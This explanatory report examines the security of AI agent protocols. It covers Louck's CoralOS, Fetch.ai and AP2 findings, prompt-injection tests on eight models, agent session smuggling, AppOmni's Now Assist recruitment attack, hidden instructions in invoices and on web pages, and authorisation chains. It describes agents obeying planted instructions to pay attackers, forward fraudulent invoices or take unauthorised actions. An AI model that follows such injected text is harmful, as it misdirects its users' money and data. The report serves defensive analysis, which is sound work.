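Louck argues that the same five structural causes recur in three independently built projects, so they must be design failures rather than isolated bugs. The table supports this only in part. It shows no unverified listings for AP2, and some findings fit their class poorly. For example, the Fetch.ai finding under "unverified payee" is a bug that can lock an agent out of its own wallet after a restart, with no attacker involved. Exposed credentials and missing permission checks do appear in all three projects, and both are familiar problems in ordinary web software.

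### Which attacks ran on real software?

Louck ran 11 of the 33 attacks against working software: nine on CoralOS, one on Fetch.ai's toolkit and one on the AP2 samples. The other 22 findings rest mainly on reading the code. Reading code can provide good evidence, since a program that never checks who is calling will accept calls from anybody. But it can't show whether another safeguard in a real company's setup would stop the attack.

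The clearest live result closely resembles the pump company's imaginary payment program. When CoralOS hires an agent from another server, it requests a payment address from that server. Louck connected CoralOS to a server that returned an attacker's address, and CoralOS accepted it without verification. The test did not include an actual transfer because the test network limited how much play money Louck could get.

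The evidence on AP2 is thinner. In the one live attack, a sample merchant server processed requests from a caller that had never identified itself. That flaw and two others exist only in the Python version of the samples. Google's Go version checks the caller's identity. Louck attributed eight of the remaining 11 AP2 findings to both versions of the code and three to the protocol's design, but demonstrated none on a running copy of AP2.

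One alleged design gap is also open to dispute. Louck says the specification doesn't enforce limits on whom an agent may pay, but AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* says that checking a payment against the user's constraints keeps both the amount and the payee within authorised limits. Louck's public version withholds the exact code locations, so outsiders will find the question harder to settle.

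The study reports a 100% attack success rate wherever it measured a structural attack live. The rate applies to attackers who already have the access they need. Depending on the attack, they must be able to run a service or directory the victim uses, read the victim's traffic or logs, or send the victim simultaneous requests. For the Fetch.ai test, Louck set up a fake directory and pointed the toolkit at it. A real attacker would first have to divert traffic from the genuine directory, and the study doesn't estimate how hard that would be.

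For flaws that leave a gap between checking for an earlier payment and recording a new one, the attack's success rate also depends on timing. Suppose the pump company's payment program checks whether an invoice has been paid, sends the money and then marks the invoice as paid. If two copies of the program handle the same invoice at once, both may find it unpaid and send the money, so the supplier gets $36,800. Louck reproduced the part of the AP2 samples that tracks used payment tokens and tried to spend each token twice. With one copy of the program running, this never worked in 200 trials. With two copies, it worked in 30% to 57% of trials, depending on the delay between the check and the record, and in every trial when Louck synchronised the requests. A small company that runs only one copy would therefore be safe from this flaw.

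Louck also released a benchmark, *AIP-BENCH* (2026), so that others can test platforms and defences against the same attacks. It has 16 scenarios: ten from CoralOS, five from AP2 and one from Fetch.ai. It scores the results with fixed rules, such as checking whether the attacker's address appears in the payment request. Many earlier benchmarks for prompt injection used a language model as the judge, which can be inconsistent or be manipulated by an injection itself.

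The public dataset, however, lists a 100% success rate for all 16 scenarios, including AP2 attacks that Louck never ran and for which the paper's summary gives no rate. It also describes the double payment as possible with a single copy of the program, which contradicts the paper's measurement.

### An example that needs a gullible model

The paper opens with a story about an agent that books a business trip. The agent searches a marketplace for a payment service and finds one whose description includes an instruction, given on a pretext, to send payments to a particular account. The agent follows the instruction, and the user's money goes to the attacker. Louck presents this as one of the 33 structural vulnerabilities and says it involves "no model error".

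But the agent in the story does make an error, because it follows instructions in an advertisement. Louck acknowledges that some models refused, and tested the attack on eight models. Each went through 180 trials, 1,440 in total, with three wordings of the description and three settings for how randomly the model chooses its words. An attack counted as successful if the model chose the attacker's address for the payment.

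| Model | Trials in which it chose the attacker's address |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% |
| Mistral Large | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 68% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% |

The poisoned-description attack on CoralOS succeeds between 0% and 100% of the time depending on the model, which makes it model-dependent by Louck's own definition. Louck splits the attack into a structural step, in which CoralOS always delivers the description to the model, and a model-dependent step, in which the model obeys it or doesn't. The split is useful for deciding who should fix what, but it makes the structural category too broad. A web page also reaches every agent that opens it, so any indirect prompt injection would count as partly structural.

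The claim of model independence holds up better for the other findings, because only the poisoned listing and the combined attack that includes it depend on deceiving a model. It is odd that the paper introduces its findings with the poisoned listing.

Louck attributes the differences between models to alignment training, the training meant to make a model behave well, because size doesn't explain them. Claude 3 Haiku, a small, old model, never complied, while the much more capable GPT-4o usually did. But Louck didn't examine how any of the models were trained, and calls a model "alignment-trained" largely because it resisted, so the label describes the results more than it explains them.

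The resistant models also differed in how useful their resistance would be to a company. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the text as prompt injection, which could lead somebody to investigate the marketplace. Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't use the attacker's address but gave no reason, so nobody would learn of the attempt. A score of zero in 180 trials is also statistically compatible with a true rate of up to 2%, or up to 20 misdirected payments per 1,000 poisoned listings an agent reads.

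Some of the numbers don't quite agree. The paper reports that the three wordings each succeeded in 48% to 56% of trials, but the results in its table average 47%, which is lower than all three. The dataset gives 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, where the paper gives zero, and names a smaller Mistral model than the paper does. These differences don't change the broad pattern. The trials cost only 72 cents in total, so they are easy to repeat on newer models.

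### A checkpoint between agents and services

As a defence, Louck built PCAT (Protocol-level Commerce Agent Trust), a program that sits between agents and the services they use and inspects the traffic. It makes five kinds of check:

- A listing must carry a valid digital signature from the marketplace or directory it came from.
- A party that names a payment destination must prove its identity, and the destination must belong to it.
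- Requests from unfamiliar websites, and attempts to redirect a user to one, don't get through. PCAT also warns when it sees a password or key in a web address.
- Checking a payment and recording it happen as a single step, so that two requests can't both pass.
- Only callers on an approved list can use sensitive tools, such as the one that completes a purchase.

In Louck's tests, PCAT cut the attack success rate to zero for four of the five structural classes. For exposed credentials, it could only warn, because the platform itself has to stop putting credentials where others can see them. PCAT let through all 10,000 legitimate requests in a separate test, and its checks typically took a fraction of a millisecond.

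"Four of the five classes" overstates PCAT's coverage. The zero applies only to attacks that pass through the traffic PCAT can see, and Louck lists 14 of the 33 findings as falling outside it. These 14 include 8 of the 13 missing permission checks, because many of those occur deep inside a platform's own code. In the reported tests, PCAT blocked ten findings and warned about one more. The dataset again shows better results than the paper, marking two of the 14 as blocked.

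Louck also says that PCAT requires no changes to any platform, but the first check works only if the marketplace signs its listings, and the second needs a system for looking up digital identities. Without that system, PCAT records the payee as unverified and lets the payment through. A company that installed PCAT on its own would get the last three checks immediately but would have to wait for others to make the first two work, and those two matter most against a false account number.

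A signature also wouldn't stop a dishonest seller, because it proves only that a listing came from the marketplace and that nobody altered it on the way. *Poisoned Mandates*, a poster by Bhorpe, Bhujang and Behera at the DEF CON 34 security conference, describes five attacks on the AP2 samples that start with text in a single product description. The attacker only needs to be a registered merchant with an ordinary shop. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) also tested prompt injection on a working AP2 prototype, on the grounds that cryptographic signatures don't protect the model's reasoning.

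AP2's security guidance assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible, and tells developers to treat every model and agent as a potential attacker. The protocol relies on records signed by the user to limit what a deceived agent can spend. This design is sensible, but it makes bugs in the code that checks those records more serious, because that code is the remaining safeguard once a model has been deceived.

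### What the three projects did

Louck notified CoralOS, Fetch.ai and Google on 6 July 2026, three weeks before publishing, and planned to withhold the attack code until 4 October. CoralOS and Fetch.ai had not replied when the paper came out. Version 1.4.0 had fixed one of the 11 flaws reported in CoralOS, a bug that let two simultaneous requests spend the same budget, but the code behind the other ten was unchanged. No later fix or public rebuttal from either project had surfaced by early December.

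CoralOS has fixed flaws that Louck had reported. *The Security Dichotomy in Agent Communication Protocols*, an article by Louck, Stulman and Dvir on CoralOS's website, summarises a 2025 study that found three problems in the CoralOS server. One let an outsider with a session's identifier connect to that session without the correct key. Version 1.1.0 fixed weak authentication for creating and joining sessions, according to entries *CVE-2026-30970* and *CVE-2026-30969* in the public vulnerability database OSV.

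The article calls the 2025 problems gaps in the implementation, not "fundamental architectural flaws". The 2026 paper describes its findings as architectural failures intrinsic to current systems, but "implementation gaps" seems a more accurate description of most of them. CoralOS fixed the budget flaw by making the check and the deduction a single step, and Google's Go programmers avoided three of the AP2 flaws without redesigning the protocol.

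Google's reward programme for open-source vulnerabilities declined the AP2 reports because of the project's category. Google doesn't pay for flaws in low-priority projects, which include samples and experiments, so the refusal doesn't necessarily mean that Google thinks Louck is wrong. Louck also filed three reports through GitHub, which hosts the code.

These bugs could spread to programs that handle real money. AP2's *Frequently Asked Questions* invites developers to use the samples as a starting point for their own agents, and a developer who does that could easily copy a missing check. It is still fair to argue that the bugs are minor, since the same FAQ explains that the samples only imitate real payment companies, and The Paypers, a payments news site, points out that version 0.2 has a pre-release number.

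### When the platform works as intended

Several well-publicised attacks on agent platforms did not involve a broken protocol. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published two of them.

*When AI Agents Go Rogue* (2025) describes an attack that Unit 42 calls agent session smuggling. Two agents that communicate over A2A can hold a long conversation and remember what they have said. A malicious agent can slip extra instructions in among its normal replies, and the other agent may follow them. eSecurity Planet lists stolen data and unauthorised actions among the possible results.

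Unlike a false invoice, a malicious agent can adjust its approach after each reply. Even so, Unit 42 says that the research reveals no vulnerability in A2A itself. That seems right, because A2A delivers the messages as it should, and the attack works only if the receiving model follows the instructions in them.

The descriptions that agents publish about themselves are a less clear-cut case. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) showed that a malicious agent can put instructions in its A2A card, which another agent's software may paste into its own model's input. The attack works only if the model follows the card's instructions, but the software's developer could reduce the risk by keeping the card's text clearly separate from the model's own instructions, or by giving the model only the fields it needs.

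Unit 42's other study, *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents*, tested the Amazon Bedrock feature that lets a supervisor agent delegate work to several others. The researchers used an Amazon demonstration application in which a supervisor and three specialised agents help customers manage their energy use. They played a legitimate customer who could type into the chatbot. All the agents ran on Amazon's Nova Premier model with the default instructions, and the researchers left Bedrock's protective features off.

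Unit 42 sent messages through to the specialised agents and got them to describe their instructions and tools. It also got the solar panel agent to file a support ticket asking for a refund the customer wasn't owed, although the agent was supposed to file tickets only for solar panel faults it couldn't resolve automatically. Unit 42 gives no success rates, so the study shows that the attacks are possible but not how reliable they are.

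Unit 42 found no vulnerability in Bedrock itself. Amazon replied that customers should turn on Guardrails, its built-in filter for prompt attacks, and Unit 42 confirmed that this stopped every attack in the study. That result covers only the attacks the researchers had already written, and the filter might miss a prompt injection with different wording. A rule in the ticket software that rejects refund requests from the solar panel agent would work however persuasive the message was.

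In November 2025, the security company AppOmni disclosed an attack on Now Assist, the AI system of the software company ServiceNow. Agents in Now Assist can discover one another and ask for help, and the default settings group them into teams. An attacker who gets text to a fairly harmless agent can therefore use it to recruit a more powerful one. According to The Hacker News (2025), the attacker could then copy sensitive company data, change records and gain more access. AppOmni says the attack worked even with ServiceNow's protection features on.

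AppOmni and ServiceNow agree on the facts but draw different conclusions. Aaron Costello, who led the research, called the discovery alarming because "it isn't a bug in the AI" but the expected result of the default settings. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* reports that ServiceNow said the system works as intended and declined to change it. The company did update its documentation to explain the risks more clearly.

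This weakness lies partly in the platform's settings. A more resistant model would obey the attacker less often, but the settings determine which agents the attacker can reach once a model does obey. AppOmni recommends having a person supervise powerful agents, turning off the option that lets them act without supervision, and keeping agents with different duties in separate teams. Customers can make these changes themselves, but many will never read the updated documentation, so ServiceNow could protect far more of them by changing the defaults.

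### From MCP into other agents

In October 2026, the Russian site SecurityLab published *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP* (Antipov, 2026), which describes security specialist Syed Anas Mohiuddin's work on attacks that cross from one protocol to another. Mohiuddin calls this "protocol pivoting". An injected instruction enters through one component, which passes it on as an ordinary request. Because the request comes from a trusted internal source, the next component may check it less strictly than it would a message from outside.

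At the pump company, the procurement agent might use MCP to read purchase orders and A2A to contact the payment agent. If somebody planted an instruction in the purchase-order database, the procurement agent could read it through MCP and pass it on through A2A. Both protocols would work correctly, but A2A would identify the sender as the company's own procurement agent, and the payment agent would receive no indication that the instruction came from a database entry.

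Antipov's main example of what such an attack might reach is a flaw in Google's MCP Toolbox, a ready-made server that connects agents to databases. The flaw, CVE-2026-14540, let an attacker make the server contact addresses it shouldn't, including ones inside a company's private network. The server is another confused deputy, since it can reach places the attacker can't. Google rated the flaw's severity 8 out of 10 and fixed it in version 1.5.0. sec-certs' *CVE-2026-14540* (2026), a separate listing, rates the flaw only as medium and dates its publication to 31 July, more than two months before the October report.

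Two other Toolbox flaws published that day are even plainer examples of structural weaknesses, because attackers can exploit them without writing any persuasive text. OSV's *CVE-2026-14541* (2026) describes one in the code that checks login tokens. Under certain settings, the server didn't check that a token was meant for it, so a token issued for an unrelated application could work. *CVE-2026-14537* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes another that let outsiders use protected tools without logging in if the company had enabled an older connection method.

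The Toolbox flaws and Mohiuddin's attack chains need different fixes. Installing version 1.5.0 fixes CVE-2026-14540 for every agent that uses the server, including those running on cheap or outdated models. The update does not stop a payment agent from trusting whatever the procurement agent sends. To address that, Antipov advises treating messages from other agents as untrusted and requiring separate authorisation for sensitive actions, so the payment agent would need more than the procurement agent's message before it sent the $18,400.

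## Have criminals attacked agent workflows yet?

Researchers carried out nearly all the attacks on agents described so far, usually on systems they had set up themselves. Criminals have started trying too. In October 2026, somebody sent fake invoices containing hidden instructions for any AI agent that read them. But as of early December, no public investigation had traced a confirmed loss to one agent deceiving another.

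News reports often mix up laboratory tests, attempts and actual thefts, so it helps to sort the evidence into four grades.

| Grade | What has happened | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory demonstration | Researchers made an attack work on a system they set up | Whether it would work at a real company, and whether any criminal has tried it |
| Disclosed flaw | Somebody found a weakness in software that others can use | Whether anybody has exploited it |
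| Attempted crime | An attacker sent or published a real attack | Whether any agent obeyed |
| Confirmed loss | A victim lost money or data, and an investigation found out how | How often it happens |

Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes a good example of the first grade. Researchers at the security company Forcepoint set up one email summariser with no protections, decided in advance what would count as success, and ran harmless and injected emails through it. The attack worked every time. This is solid evidence about an unprotected summariser, but not about what criminals are doing. The flaws in CoralOS and Google's MCP Toolbox belong to the second grade.

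### The $88,000 invoices

The clearest attempt so far to attack an agent's workflow is a new campaign of fake invoices that the email security company Sublime saw on 22 October 2026. Sublime described it on 26 October in *Invoice fraud campaign adds prompt injection aimed at email AI agents*, a post listed on its page *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools*. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) gives a fuller account.

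Most of the emails went to financial controllers, the managers who run a company's accounting. Each appeared to come from a co-founder or chief executive of the controller's company and included an invoice for about $88,000 from a North American cybersecurity company. A 10% discount was about to expire, and a fabricated thread made it look as though the purchase was already being discussed. The emails closely resemble the million fake ServiceNow invoices that Microsoft described in September.

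The new part was text the controller couldn't see. It contained a request for any AI agent reading the mailbox to forward the email and its PDF to accounts payable at the same company.

The agent would only have to forward an invoice, not pay anybody or steal anything, but this would give the attacker a useful handoff. A stranger's invoice would reach accounts payable from the company's own financial controller, and a clerk or another agent might well assume the controller had looked at it. Forwarding invoices is also routine work for a mail agent, so software that looks for unusual behaviour could easily miss it. The controller might spot the fraud and delete the email only after the agent had forwarded it.

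Sublime tried the message on several models. Some did not mention the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and some flagged the injection and recommended reporting the email. Trent does not report any of the models, or any agent at a targeted company, following the hidden instruction, so the campaign counts as an attempted crime.

The tests are less reassuring than they sound. They seem to have involved mainly summaries, and a model that can only write a summary can't forward an email. A model that didn't mention the hidden text may have ignored it, or other software may have removed the text before the model received it. The models that repeated the text in a summary could also cause trouble in a chain of agents. A person who read the summary would probably find the order suspicious, but another agent would receive it as visible text from an agent it works with, and might follow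 it.

Trent expects such attacks to spread as other criminals copy what works. That is plausible, but nobody has shown that this attack worked, and Trent also describes attacks on inbox agents as experimental.

### What hidden text is usually for

Most hidden text in criminal email has had a simpler purpose, which is to get the email past a filter.

SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes an early case found by the security company StrongestLayer. On 6 September 2025, attackers sent an email with a fake Booking.com invoice. They included hidden text meant to convince any language model checking the message that it was a normal, low-risk business email. The prompt injection was a new way to deliver a fairly old attack, in which the attachment exploited a Windows flaw patched in 2022 to run the attackers' code. StrongestLayer's account doesn't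 establish that the hidden text fooled any scanner.

Bertiger and Wescott, two researchers at Sublime Security, reported in May 2026 that the most common kind of hidden text they saw was harmless writing with no instructions in it, such as part of an Adidas newsletter or a scene from a romance novel. Attackers added it to their emails in the hope that an AI filter would judge the whole message harmless. Sublime calls this "indirect" prompt injection because it tries to mislead a filter, and uses "direct" for attempts to make an agent do something. This differs from the usual terminology, in which the October invoices are indirect injection too. The romance novel arguably isn't prompt injection at all, since it gives the model no instruction to follow.

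Headline-making injections, in which a model obeys an outrageous command, made up less than 1% of what Bertiger and Wescott saw. They suggest that developers already expect and defend against such attacks. They also predict that attacks on agents that manage mailboxes will stay rare until such agents are common. If the scarcity of these agents explains the low figure better than developers' defenses do, the figure is weak evidence of how safe the agents will be once most companies have them.

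Wescott told IT Brew that Sublime had seen a few dozen unique cases of the harmless-text trick in one week, but "We did not see it work". Sublime benefits if people think its filter catches these emails. But it also sells protection against prompt injection, so it has little reason to play down the threat, and its statement that the dramatic attacks are rare is fairly credible.

*Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, June 2026) describes a password-stealing campaign whose hidden text was much closer to the researchers' demonstrations. The text was written as though an AI were speaking, but its purpose was still to stop a security scanner from noticing the phishing link. Scholten and Filar report that almost all the prompt injection Sublime had been seeing in real email was meant to get the message judged harmless.

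Microsoft found an even larger gap between what hidden text looked like and what it did. Its researchers searched emails for a type of invisible character that prompt injection research had made well known. The search flagged about 21,000 emails on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. The daily total reached 2.37 million later that month. Counting every flagged email as a prompt injection would have wrongly suggested that attacks rose sixtyfold overnight.

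When the researchers examined a sample, they found no instructions to an AI. The senders were offering fake business loans and had used the characters to hide financial words from filters. Finance-themed senders like these sent about 96% of the emails the search flagged. The trick wasn't very effective against Microsoft, whose checks flagged over 99% of the messages without relying on the characters.

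Researchers sometimes can't tell what an attacker wanted, even after a close look. One who found what looked like AI instructions in a Gmail phishing email told TechNadu, in *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection*, that they could also be meaningless filler or a false clue.

Filter evasion still matters to a chain of agents. At the pump company, a spam filter would check each email before the email agent read it. If the filter wrongly passed the fake notice about the supplier's new bank account, the email agent would get no indication of how close the decision had been. The attacker would have reached the agent by evading the filter, which criminals already do on a large scale.

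The October invoices may be part of a change in what attackers target. Earlier that month, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails meant to manipulate both people and their AI assistants.

### Instructions on live websites

Agents also read web pages, and there is more evidence about what people hide in them because anyone can search the public web. In a study published in April 2026, Google researchers searched saved copies of websites for known prompt injection patterns, then used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false alarms, according to SecurityWeek. There were a great many false alarms because research papers and security blogs often quote prompt injections to explain them.

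The real injections included harmless pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, attempts to influence search results and some malicious attacks. A few were meant to make an agent send private data. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes the researchers' view that attackers had not yet used the more advanced published methods at scale. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to a summary by daily.dev, a news aggregator. The study left out social media and could find only patterns that Google already knew.

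Unit 42 reported in March 2026 on injections it had found on live websites. The most common aim, at 28.6%, was to make an AI produce something irrelevant. Another 14.2% were meant to make an agent destroy data, and about 6% were meant to make it spend money. Individual pages contained instructions to buy running shoes, make a donation or take out a subscription.

These percentages describe the instructions in the text. Unit 42 has little information about which attacks succeed, so it rates severity by the attacker's apparent aim, and a page can get the highest rating without harming anybody. One scam advertisement contained 24 attempts to get an AI advertisement checker to approve it. Unit 42 believes this was the first reported attack of its kind on such a checker, but knows of no confirmed case where one worked on a checker in real use.

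Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten more injections that Forcepoint found on live sites. Two involve money, including a hidden request for an agent to send $5,000 through PayPal. Sewani considers this request ready for immediate use because it specifies the amount, the account and the steps. But the article doesn't identify anyone who lost money, and some of the other injections are hardly criminal, such as one that tries to get an AI to write a poem about corn.

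Unit 42's report also describes the $5,000 request on the same website, so the two reports partly describe the same evidence. The PayPal account has the same name as a related website where Unit 42 found the request. A thief would usually try harder to hide, so the request could just as well be a joke, but an agent with access to a PayPal account might still pay.

Secondhand accounts can easily misreport attempted attacks as successful ones. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. A summary in the OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) states that the agents made unauthorised payments and that the campaigns caused financial losses. The summary, which is labelled as AI-written,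 gives no victim or amount, so it's safer to treat Zscaler's cases as attempted crimes.

Some criminals apparently expect to make money by selling the tools. *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that researchers at Proofpoint, another security company, found such tools advertised in July 2026 from about $150 a month. Some made malicious emails and PDFs, while others targeted calendar invitations and web pages. The advertisements are good evidence that the sellers expect buyers, but much weaker evidence that the tools work. Several of the techniques were still experimental, and Proofpoint had not established that attackers were using them widely.

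### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole $6.34 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, in an attack that involved one of the company's own AI tools. The confirmed loss is about twice the total that victims of business email compromise reported to the FBI for all of 2025.

Binance described a months-long intrusion. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) lists a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and an internal AI tool among the steps. Internal AI tools helped the attackers reach the devices of engineers who worked on the exchange's wallets, according to *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (EconoTimes, 2026). Binance had replaced 98% of the affected assets by 31 October. It also rebuilt systems and withdrew credentials connected with the affected engineers, according to *Binance says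 fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026).

Commentators differ on how much to blame AI. The headline of *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (Landymore, 2026) attributes the hack to employees "vibe coding", or letting an AI write software with little checking. A security expert interviewed in The Jerusalem Post (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*) agrees that Binance's own AI tools became part of the hack, but also points to the risk from fake job interviews.

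An explanation that includes the fake interview fits the published sequence of events better than one that blames vibe coding alone. Fake recruiters and tampered software are familiar methods, and either can get an attacker into a company that uses no AI. The AI tool may still have been essential, even if it wasn't the main cause, because it isn't clear whether the hackers could have reached the wallet engineers without it. Much of the evidence comes from Binance, which has an interest in how people assign blame.

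Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (2026) calls the internal AI tools "compromised", which could mean that the hackers took control of them or that they fed them misleading text. Only feeding them misleading text would make the tools confused deputies, and even that wouldn't require one agent to deceive another. The theft shows that an internal AI tool can help attackers move through a company, but it isn't a confirmed case of a failed handoff between agents.

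### Would anybody recognise a real case?

Other kinds of prompt injection may already have harmed a few victims. Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (May 2026) reported only a handful of documented victims. But if a loss did involve one agent deceiving another, the affected company might never find out.

Poor logs are one reason. Eftsure's *Can your AI agents be manipulated into sending money* warns that an agent may leave a tidy record of a wrong action, and that the company may discover the loss only when it reconciles its accounts. Eftsure has a commercial interest in this warning, but the pump example supports it. The logs there would accurately show that the procurement agent reported a match and the payment agent paid $18,400. An investigator would need the original email and a record of what each agent received to find the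 mistake, but the email agent may have compressed its notes since then.

The company might also keep quiet about the loss, particularly if its customers or insurers would ask why an AI could send money. If it did report the theft, it would probably describe a fake supplier and a changed bank account, which the FBI would count as business email compromise. That description wouldn't show whether a clerk or an agent had acted on the email. Searches for hidden text could miss the attack too, because a false bank notice doesn't need any.

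Security companies supply most of the evidence on real attacks, but their view is limited. An email filter can record what arrives, but if it blocks a message, nobody learns whether the customer's agent would have obeyed it. If the filter misses the message, the company may never hear about it. These companies also profit from concern about AI attacks, which is a reason to be careful with words like "weaponized" in reports that describe no victim.

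The same interest makes it less likely that widespread losses have gone unnoticed. Many companies are looking for the first well-documented theft through a chain of deceived agents, and finding it would be excellent publicity. None has produced one, which is decent evidence that such thefts aren't yet common.

The absence of known attacks is only weak evidence that there have been none. If 1% of the business email compromise complaints in 2025 had involved one agent misleading another, that would be about 248 cases, with losses of roughly $30 million. Reported losses from this kind of fraud rose by $280 million that year, so those cases would be impossible to see in the totals.

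## How can an agent prove who authorised a message?

Anyone investigating a misdirected $18,400 payment would want to know who told the payment agent to send it and who authorised them to do so. The payment agent could use the same information before it pays. Security products often promise this as "authentication", but the word can cover four different questions, and a system may resolve one without resolving the others.

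| Question | What can answer it | What could go wrong at the pump company |
|---|---|---|
| Who sent this message? | A signature or a login | An outsider poses as the procurement agent |
| Has anybody altered it? | A signature | Somebody changes the amount on the way |
| On whose authority does the sender act? | Signed grants that start with a person | The procurement agent asks for a payment that nobody gave it the power to request |
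| Is this action within that authority? | A comparison of the action with the limits in those grants | An agent with a $20,000 limit asks for $25,000 |

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) uses "authentication" only for confirming an identity and "authorization" for deciding what that identity may do.

None of the four questions is about whether the message is true. For this reason, Surapani and colleagues suggest keeping separate records of who passed authority to whom and where the content came from. In the fake bank notice example, authority passes legitimately from the company's finance manager to the procurement agent and then to the payment agent. The false account number comes from a stranger's email, so only the record of content would show the problem. Most of the methods below deal with authority.

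### Signatures, tokens and credentials

A digital signature uses two matching keys. The sender keeps the private key secret and gives out the public key. To sign a message, the sender's software computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the message does. It then uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature. The receiver's software uses the public key to check that the signature fits the message. If somebody changes $18,400 to $19,400 in transit, the check fails, and they can't produce a new valid signature without the private key.

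Signing works only if the receiver has the right public key and the sender has kept the private key secret. Even then, if the software signs whatever the procurement agent's model writes, a message that the model wrote because of a prompt injection will get a valid signature.

Agents usually log in to services with a token, a string of characters that a login server issues. A bearer token works for whoever has it, because the service checks that the token is genuine and in date but not who is presenting it. A thief who copies one from a log can therefore use it until it expires.

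A holder-bound token includes a fingerprint of the holder's public key. The holder has to prove with each request or connection that it has the matching private key, so a copied token is useless on its own. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, completed one way of doing this in 2020 and another in 2023. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) tested this protection with their own software. A stolen token failed on its own, but it worked when the thief could also pass as the agent it belonged to.

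Signatures and holder-bound tokens don't necessarily stop replay, in which an attacker sends a genuine message a second time. The usual remedy is a nonce, a random value used only once. The sender puts a new one in each message, and the receiver refuses any message whose nonce it has already recorded. The receiver has to check and record the nonce in a single step to avoid the double-payment flaw in the AP2 sample code. Two payment servers would also have to share one list of recorded nonces.

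A verifiable credential is a set of claims about somebody or something, signed by an issuer. The holder presents it to a verifier, who can check the signature without contacting the issuer, much as a border officer checks a passport. South and colleagues point out that a holder can choose to reveal only the claims a situation requires, but that ordinary login systems have better-tested ways to renew and cancel access.

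AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) describes one use of these credentials. AGNTCY, a project that develops identity software for agents, issues each agent a badge stating who published it and what it can do. A fraudster can also issue credentials, and AGNTCY warns that a valid badge shows where the claims came from but not whether the issuer can be trusted.

### A $20,000 limit, link by link

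Suppose that on Monday the finance manager signs a grant for the procurement agent that allows payments to approved suppliers, up to $20,000 in total, until Friday evening. On Wednesday the $18,400 pump invoice arrives, and the procurement agent matches it to the order. The agent then signs a narrower grant, which lets the payment agent pay this supplier $18,400 for this invoice, once, by the end of the day. It attaches the manager's grant and includes that grant's hash in the new one, so that nobody can swap in a different grant from the manager.

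These two grants form a delegation chain, the sequence by which a person's authority reaches the agent that finally acts. Before the payment agent can send any money, ordinary software checks the chain from the manager's end:

1. The manager's signature is valid, and the company lets this manager approve payments of this size.
2. The manager's grant names the procurement agent, and the procurement agent signed the next one.
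3. The procurement agent's grant names the payment agent.
4. Both grants are still in date.
5. The supplier is on the approved list, and $18,400 is no more than $20,000.
6. Nobody has used the procurement agent's grant before, and the week's payments still total $20,000 or less.

If all six checks pass, the software looks up the account number in the supplier file and pays. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposal for extending a common login standard to agents, has similar rules. The system must check the whole chain, and no party may grant more authority than it has.

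| What changes | What happens |
|---|---|
| The manager's grant is missing | No payment. The procurement agent's signature shows who asked, but not that anybody gave it the power to |
| The procurement agent's grant is missing | No payment. The manager's grant names a different agent |
| The procurement agent grants $25,000 | No payment. The signature is genuine, but $25,000 is more than $20,000 |
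| Somebody edits the amount after signing | No payment. The signature no longer fits |
| Somebody sends the same grant twice | One payment. The software has already recorded the grant as used |
| The grants arrive the following Monday | No payment. Both have expired |
| The supplier file contains a fraudster's account number | The fraudster gets $18,400 |

The software has to check every link in the chain, as the $25,000 grant shows. A prompt injection could make the procurement agent sign such a grant, and software that checked only the latest signature would accept it. Checking the whole chain limits the loss but doesn't rule it out, since an injected request for $19,900 to an approved supplier would still pass.

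The weekly total is easy to overlook. After the pumps, the manager's grant has $1,600 left for the week. If another approved supplier sends a $5,000 invoice on Thursday, the invoice is well under the $20,000 limit, but paying it would bring the week's payments to $23,400. A signature doesn't show how much has already been spent, so the software has to keep a running total. Surapani and colleagues list limiting the combined effect of many separately permitted actions among the main unsolved problems in agent authorisation.

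In the last row of the table, the company loses the money even though the chain works as designed, so signed grants can't replace a call-back before any change to the supplier file.

### How A2A identifies agents

The A2A protocol mostly uses the same security as ordinary websites. Its specification requires encrypted connections for systems in real use and recommends that the calling agent check the server's certificate, as a web browser does. The caller gets its login details separately and sends them with every request, and the server must check them each time.

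The card that an agent publishes about itself can carry a signature. Ordinary software converts the card to a standard form, so that the same content always produces the same bytes, and then signs it. This guards against an attacker who copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address to divert that agent's work. Ghumare recommends that callers check signatures before anything else, because "an unverified card is a URL a stranger chose for you". The signature protects only the card's content, so the caller still has to decide whether to send work to the organisation behind the key.

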